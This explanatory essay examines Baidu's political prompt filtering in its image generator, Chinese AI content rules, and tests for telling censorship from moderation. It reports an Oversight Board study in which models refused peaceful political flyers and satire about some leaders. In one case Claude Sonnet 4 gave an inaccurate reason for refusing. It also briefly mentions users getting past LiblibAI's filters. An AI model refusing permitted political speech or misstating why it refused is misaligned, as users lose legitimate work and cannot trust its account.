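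In March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued the *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence*, which builds on the labelling duty in the deep synthesis provisions. Labelling a banned picture as synthetic does not make it legal.

In April 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV revealed that users of LiblibAI, a Chinese image and video generator, had used complicated prompts to get past its filters and make sexually explicit videos, according to OECD's *LiblibAI Generates Inappropriate Content Due to Moderation Failure*, a machine-written incident summary. The company apologised and tightened its moderation. The summary mentions no official penalty, so exposure on state television may have been enough pressure to make the company act.

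The case concerned sex, as did the best-known criminal case Wang describes. In 2016, a court sentenced the head of the video service Kuaibo to 42 months in prison because the service hosted pornography. Neither case shows what would happen to a company whose model drew the Tank Man, so companies have to guess, which gives them another reason to block too much.

### Did the law make Baidu do it?

There is a good case that Chinese rules required Baidu to block political prompts in 2022. Baidu had to keep a database for recognising unlawful information, and it faced a general ban on content that harms the state. From the draft rules of January 2022, it could also expect a duty to check inputs and results, and the final version of that duty was almost the same. A large Chinese company that launched an image generator with no political filter would have taken a serious legal risk.

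Baidu's choice of blocked words is harder to explain by law. The ban on harming people's reputations could in theory justify blocking Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, but it would also justify blocking pop stars, and Yang describes users generating images of celebrities without trouble. The 2020 provisions mention the national flag only to prohibit its use in illegal marketing, and they encourage content that promotes Xi Jinping's political thought, so a respectful portrait of Xi was hardly illegal. Baidu's search engine was subject to the same general bans and usually showed results from approved sources instead of none. The image demo lacked that option, but Baidu could still have written narrower blocking rules for it.

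The algorithm provisions apply to services within mainland China, but the Hugging Face version of the demo was for international users. Chinese rules may have covered it anyway because Baidu's own servers handled the requests, or Baidu may just have found it easier to use one filter everywhere. Its later chatbot, Ernie, behaved similarly. In tests for Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI*, Ernie's answers followed the official line in Chinese, English, French and Japanese, even though the testers had set their accounts to New York.

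Most likely, the law required Baidu to filter something and Baidu decided how much. Legal duty and the company's own caution are hard to separate, because vague duties work by making companies cautious. It is unclear whether an official ever told Baidu to block particular words in this demo. Government instructions do shape companies' word lists, as Yang notes, but they do not appear in the published regulations. The blocked prompts don't reveal who chose them, since "Xi Jinping" could be on a list from the Cyberspace Administration or on one compiled by a cautious engineer. An internal list that recorded the origin of each entry would settle the question.

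Giada Pistilli, Hugging Face's principal ethicist, suggested in 2022 that Baidu publish a document explaining whether it blocked words because the law required it to or because it thought the content was wrong. About three years later, Reporters Without Borders asked the company about its moderation policies and got no answer.

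## How political censorship differs from other content moderation

All the large company-hosted image generators refused some prompts in 2022, so Baidu was not unusual in doing so. The strongest evidence that its political blocking was different in kind is Tiananmen Square, which the Western services would draw. The evidence from leaders' names is weaker, because OpenAI blocked those too and another American company specifically banned Xi Jinping's.

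### The argument and its weak points

Badiucao, the cartoonist who was among the first to notice Baidu's filter, opposes all moderation of image generators, including DALL-E 2's. He thinks he should decide what is acceptable in his own art. But he told Yang that limits based on "commonly agreed-upon moral standards" differ from a government's ban on whatever harms the country or the government itself. Ars Technica adds that OpenAI chose its limits voluntarily, without pressure from the US government. Together, these points suggest the following argument:

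1. Most people accept some limits on moral grounds, such as a ban on sexual or violent pictures.
2. Baidu's block on "Tiananmen Square" has no such grounds. It keeps an embarrassing subject out of sight for the government's benefit.
3. OpenAI was free to drop its limits, but Baidu was not free to drop its political filter.
4. A government that controls how people depict it can suppress criticism of its own conduct. A ban on nudity gives nobody that power.
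5. Baidu's political blocking therefore differs in kind from OpenAI's limits.

Neither article states the fourth step, but without it the argument shows only that the two sets of limits have different origins. The third step is only partly true, since Baidu probably chose many of the blocked words itself. Ars Technica also lists "political content" among OpenAI's restrictions, so OpenAI's limits were not purely moral.

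Giada Pistilli of Hugging Face doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between censorship and moderation, because cultures and legal systems differ. For example, she says France keeps religious symbols out of public life in the name of secularism, while the United States allows all of them for the same reason. (French law is narrower and mainly concerns state schools and public employees.) This is a good objection to the idea of common moral standards, but it does less to excuse the block on Tiananmen Square. The Chinese authorities suppress discussion of 1989, so nobody knows what Chinese users would find acceptable if they could talk about it freely.

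The Decoder argues that such blocking is not unique to China, since DALL-E 2, Midjourney and the web version of Stable Diffusion all rejected certain prompts. But its tests provide some of the best evidence that ERNIE-ViLG's political blocking was different, because the Western services accepted "Tian'anmen Square" and "democracy" without restriction. DALL-E 2 also produced photorealistic pictures of protesters on the square.

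### Four possible tests

One way to separate political censorship from other moderation is by who decides. A company's ban applies only to its own service, while a government can impose one on every service in the country. This test fails when a company censors on a government's behalf without an order, as Chinese firms often do under vague laws. It would also classify as political censorship some laws that few people object to, such as those against images of child abuse.

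Badiucao's distinction depends more on whose interest a limit protects than on who compiled the list of blocked words. That explains why blocking "revolution" is more troubling than blocking nudity. But a limit often protects more than one interest. A ban on fake photographs of a president, for example, protects voters from deception and the president from ridicule. Outsiders can't observe a company's motives, but they can check whether it treats the leaders of different countries alike.

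A third test is whether the company publishes and explains its rules. Users who know a rule can dispute it or choose another service, and Baidu gave them no such chance. But a published rule can still be unfair, such as China's published ban on content that harms the state's honour. A company may also have a good reason to keep a word list secret, since people who want to make abusive pictures could use a public list to learn which words to avoid.

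The remaining test is whether users can turn to an unfiltered alternative. Stable Diffusion came with a safety filter, but anyone who ran the model on their own computer could switch it off. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, wanted to keep both governments and companies from censoring image models. He wrote on Reddit that people who make such models and services should be "free to do what they think best". Taken literally, this also allows a company to filter its own website, as Stability AI did.

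Whether users have alternatives is a good measure of the harm a block does. A user in Berlin whose prompt was refused by Baidu's demo could use other image generators, although none handled Chinese subjects as well. People in China had fewer options because the same laws applied to every public service there. But knowing whether alternatives exist does little to explain why a company blocked something, and running a generator at home requires suitable hardware and some skill.

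### Hard cases from image and voice generators

| Case | Who decided | Who benefited | Published explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu blocked "Tiananmen Square" | Baidu, under legal pressure | the Chinese state | none |
| Baidu blocked its chief executive's name | probably Baidu | Robin Li and the company | none |
| DALL-E 2 blocked Joe Biden and Angela Merkel | OpenAI | the people depicted, and anyone a fake might deceive | a general content policy |
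| Midjourney blocked "Jinping" | Midjourney | Xi and, by its founder's account, users in China | chat messages, but no word list |
| Hugging Face removed voice models of Xi | Hugging Face | Xi | terms of use, applied unevenly |

DALL-E 2 was the strictest of the Western generators on public figures. According to The Decoder, OpenAI threatened to ban users permanently after several warnings. The reported tests cover only two politicians, but Yang describes a general ban on the faces of public figures, with no exception for any country. The rule gave no government special protection, but it made political caricature difficult, which benefits people in office more than their critics.

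Midjourney is the harder case, since it allowed images of Biden and Merkel but not Xi. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2023) describes Xi as the only world leader whose likeness the company banned. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, explained the decision on the chat service Discord in 2022: "We just want to minimize drama." He wrote that political satire was not acceptable in China and could eventually endanger people there who used the service. In a fuller version of the quotation, which the writer Tim Boucher takes from the Washington Post, Holz says that letting people in China use the service matters more than letting other users make satire. Fox News reports that Holz also said the ban came only after users had abused the tool. According to the technology blog Techdirt, he would not publish the full list of restricted terms, which also included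 "Afghanistan".

Concern for users in China is a respectable reason for Midjourney to block Xi's name, but the ban applied everywhere, including to people in no danger. No known order from Beijing required it, so it was ordinary company moderation if judged by who made the decision. It seems better to judge it by whose interest it protected, because Midjourney gave Xi a protection that it denied to other leaders, and did so because his government punishes satire. The ban resembles Baidu's block on the same name by that test, though it was much narrower.

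Baidu's block on Robin Li's name was self-interested and unexplained, but calling it political censorship would apply the term too broadly, unless Baidu blocked the name to please officials.

Hugging Face only hosted the page for Baidu's demo and had no control over the filter. It could have refused to host the demo or added a warning.

Hugging Face itself later removed several models that generated Xi Jinping's singing voice. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that a co-founder gave two reasons for one removal: making models for "political purposes" broke the terms of the underlying software, and Hugging Face's own rules forbade impersonation without consent. Both reasons seem to apply equally to the models of Biden's singing voice that remained on the site. It is conceivable that the company wanted to placate Beijing, since the removals came to light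 weeks after it confirmed that China had blocked its website. But the inconsistency could also have arisen because people complained only about the Xi models.

### Politicians in later image generators

Midjourney later extended its restrictions to American politicians. In 2023 Boucher found that it rejected a prompt for Biden in a hospital gown. Before the 2024 presidential election, the company blocked both Biden and Donald Trump. When Associated Press reporters asked for an image of the two men shaking hands at the beach, they got a "Banned Prompt Detected" warning, then an abuse alert when they tried again, according to *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms*. Holz described the measure as temporary. Nover's *Midjourney quiets down politics* quotes him telling users, "I don't really care about political speech." The change made Midjourney treat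 leaders more evenly but left its users less room for satire.

OpenAI, by contrast, began in March 2025 to allow pictures of adult public figures in ChatGPT's new image generator and let individuals opt out. The opt-out is available to leaders of every country, but politicians can also use it to avoid caricature.

### American models that refuse to criticise Xi

In August 2026, the OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics*, a machine-written incident summary, described American models that often refused to criticise Xi but readily criticised leaders of democracies. The description matches *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, which the Oversight Board published in July 2026. The board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. Meta funds it through a trust but had no role in the study.

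In March 2026, the board tested ten language models from six companies, including the Chinese firm DeepSeek, with seven prompts about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticising authority, while the other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) have no such laws or seldom enforce them. The board repeated each prompt five times and collected 13,524 answers. It sent the prompts in English from an Australian internet address and turned off the cloud providers' optional content filters, so the refusals probably came from the models' training.

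When the board asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the others. The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
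| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi, and Gemini 3 Pro refused three. All three produced every flyer the board requested against Trump and King Charles III.

The models refused 92% of prompts asking them to justify or satirise violence for the restrictive countries and 94% for the others. Refusals based on a widely shared objection to violence therefore hardly depended on the country, while refusals of peaceful criticism did. This pattern fits Badiucao's distinction quite well.

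The board could not determine the cause. The models may reflect official attitudes in their training data, or developers may have made them cautious about legal and physical risks. Local law can't fully explain the pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four places with permissive laws. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick produced every requested flyer against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, although Turkey punishes such criticism.

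A May 2026 study in *Nature* gives some support to the training-data explanation. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the researchers further trained an older Meta model on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state. Its answers were then friendlier to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. They also put the same questions to commercial models in two languages. Claude Opus gave the more favourable answer about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese 88.2% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 84% of the time. Neither study found that Beijing had deliberately manipulated the American models. The Oversight Board's prompts were all in English, so a difference between languages cannot directly explain its results.

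Meta declined to comment to Osmonbekov, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond. The Associated Press had also written to several companies in July, but its report, published by ABC News as *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), includes no reply from them.

It is possible that nobody chose to protect Xi, but the effect still favours him, and users get no reliable explanation. Two of the ten models refused none of the flyers or limericks, so users have alternatives. The results concern written text, so they don't show how the same companies' image generators behave.

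The contrast between voluntary American limits and compulsory Chinese ones has also become less clear since 2022. In July 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy against AI companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the premise speculative. If the commission adopts the policy, American companies will have to consider the government's view of political bias when they train their models. This would be state pressure, though far short of a ban on criticising the president.

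### What published reasons could settle

If Baidu had published its reasons for blocking prompts, as Pistilli proposed, it could have answered questions that outside tests could not. It could have explained whether it blocked "British government" deliberately or by accident, and why its chief executive was on the blocklist. It could also have said which words it believed the law required it to block, which ones its staff had added, and whether the international demo needed the same filter as the Chinese one. These explanations would not have shown that the blocking was justified, since it would still be censorship even if the law required it.

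If an official privately orders a company to block a word, the company may not be free to disclose the order. In that case, even an honest document from Baidu could have been incomplete, and readers would have had no way to tell what was missing.

Published reasons can also be wrong. In one refusal, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it could not make a protest flyer against Xi "or any other political leader", yet it made them against Trump. The Oversight Board warns that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable. Hugging Face's stated rules also don't explain why it kept the Biden models. Outsiders can catch such inconsistencies without the company's help by repeating a request with different leaders' names.

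The board wants AI companies to disclose government requests that affect a model at any stage, from training to after release. It also wants them to tell users when a law, a company policy or informal government pressure has shaped an answer, and to name the country concerned. Meta, Google and X already publish some information about government requests to remove posts or search results. Baidu would probably find informal pressure the hardest to disclose, because it depends on the goodwill of the officials who would apply it.
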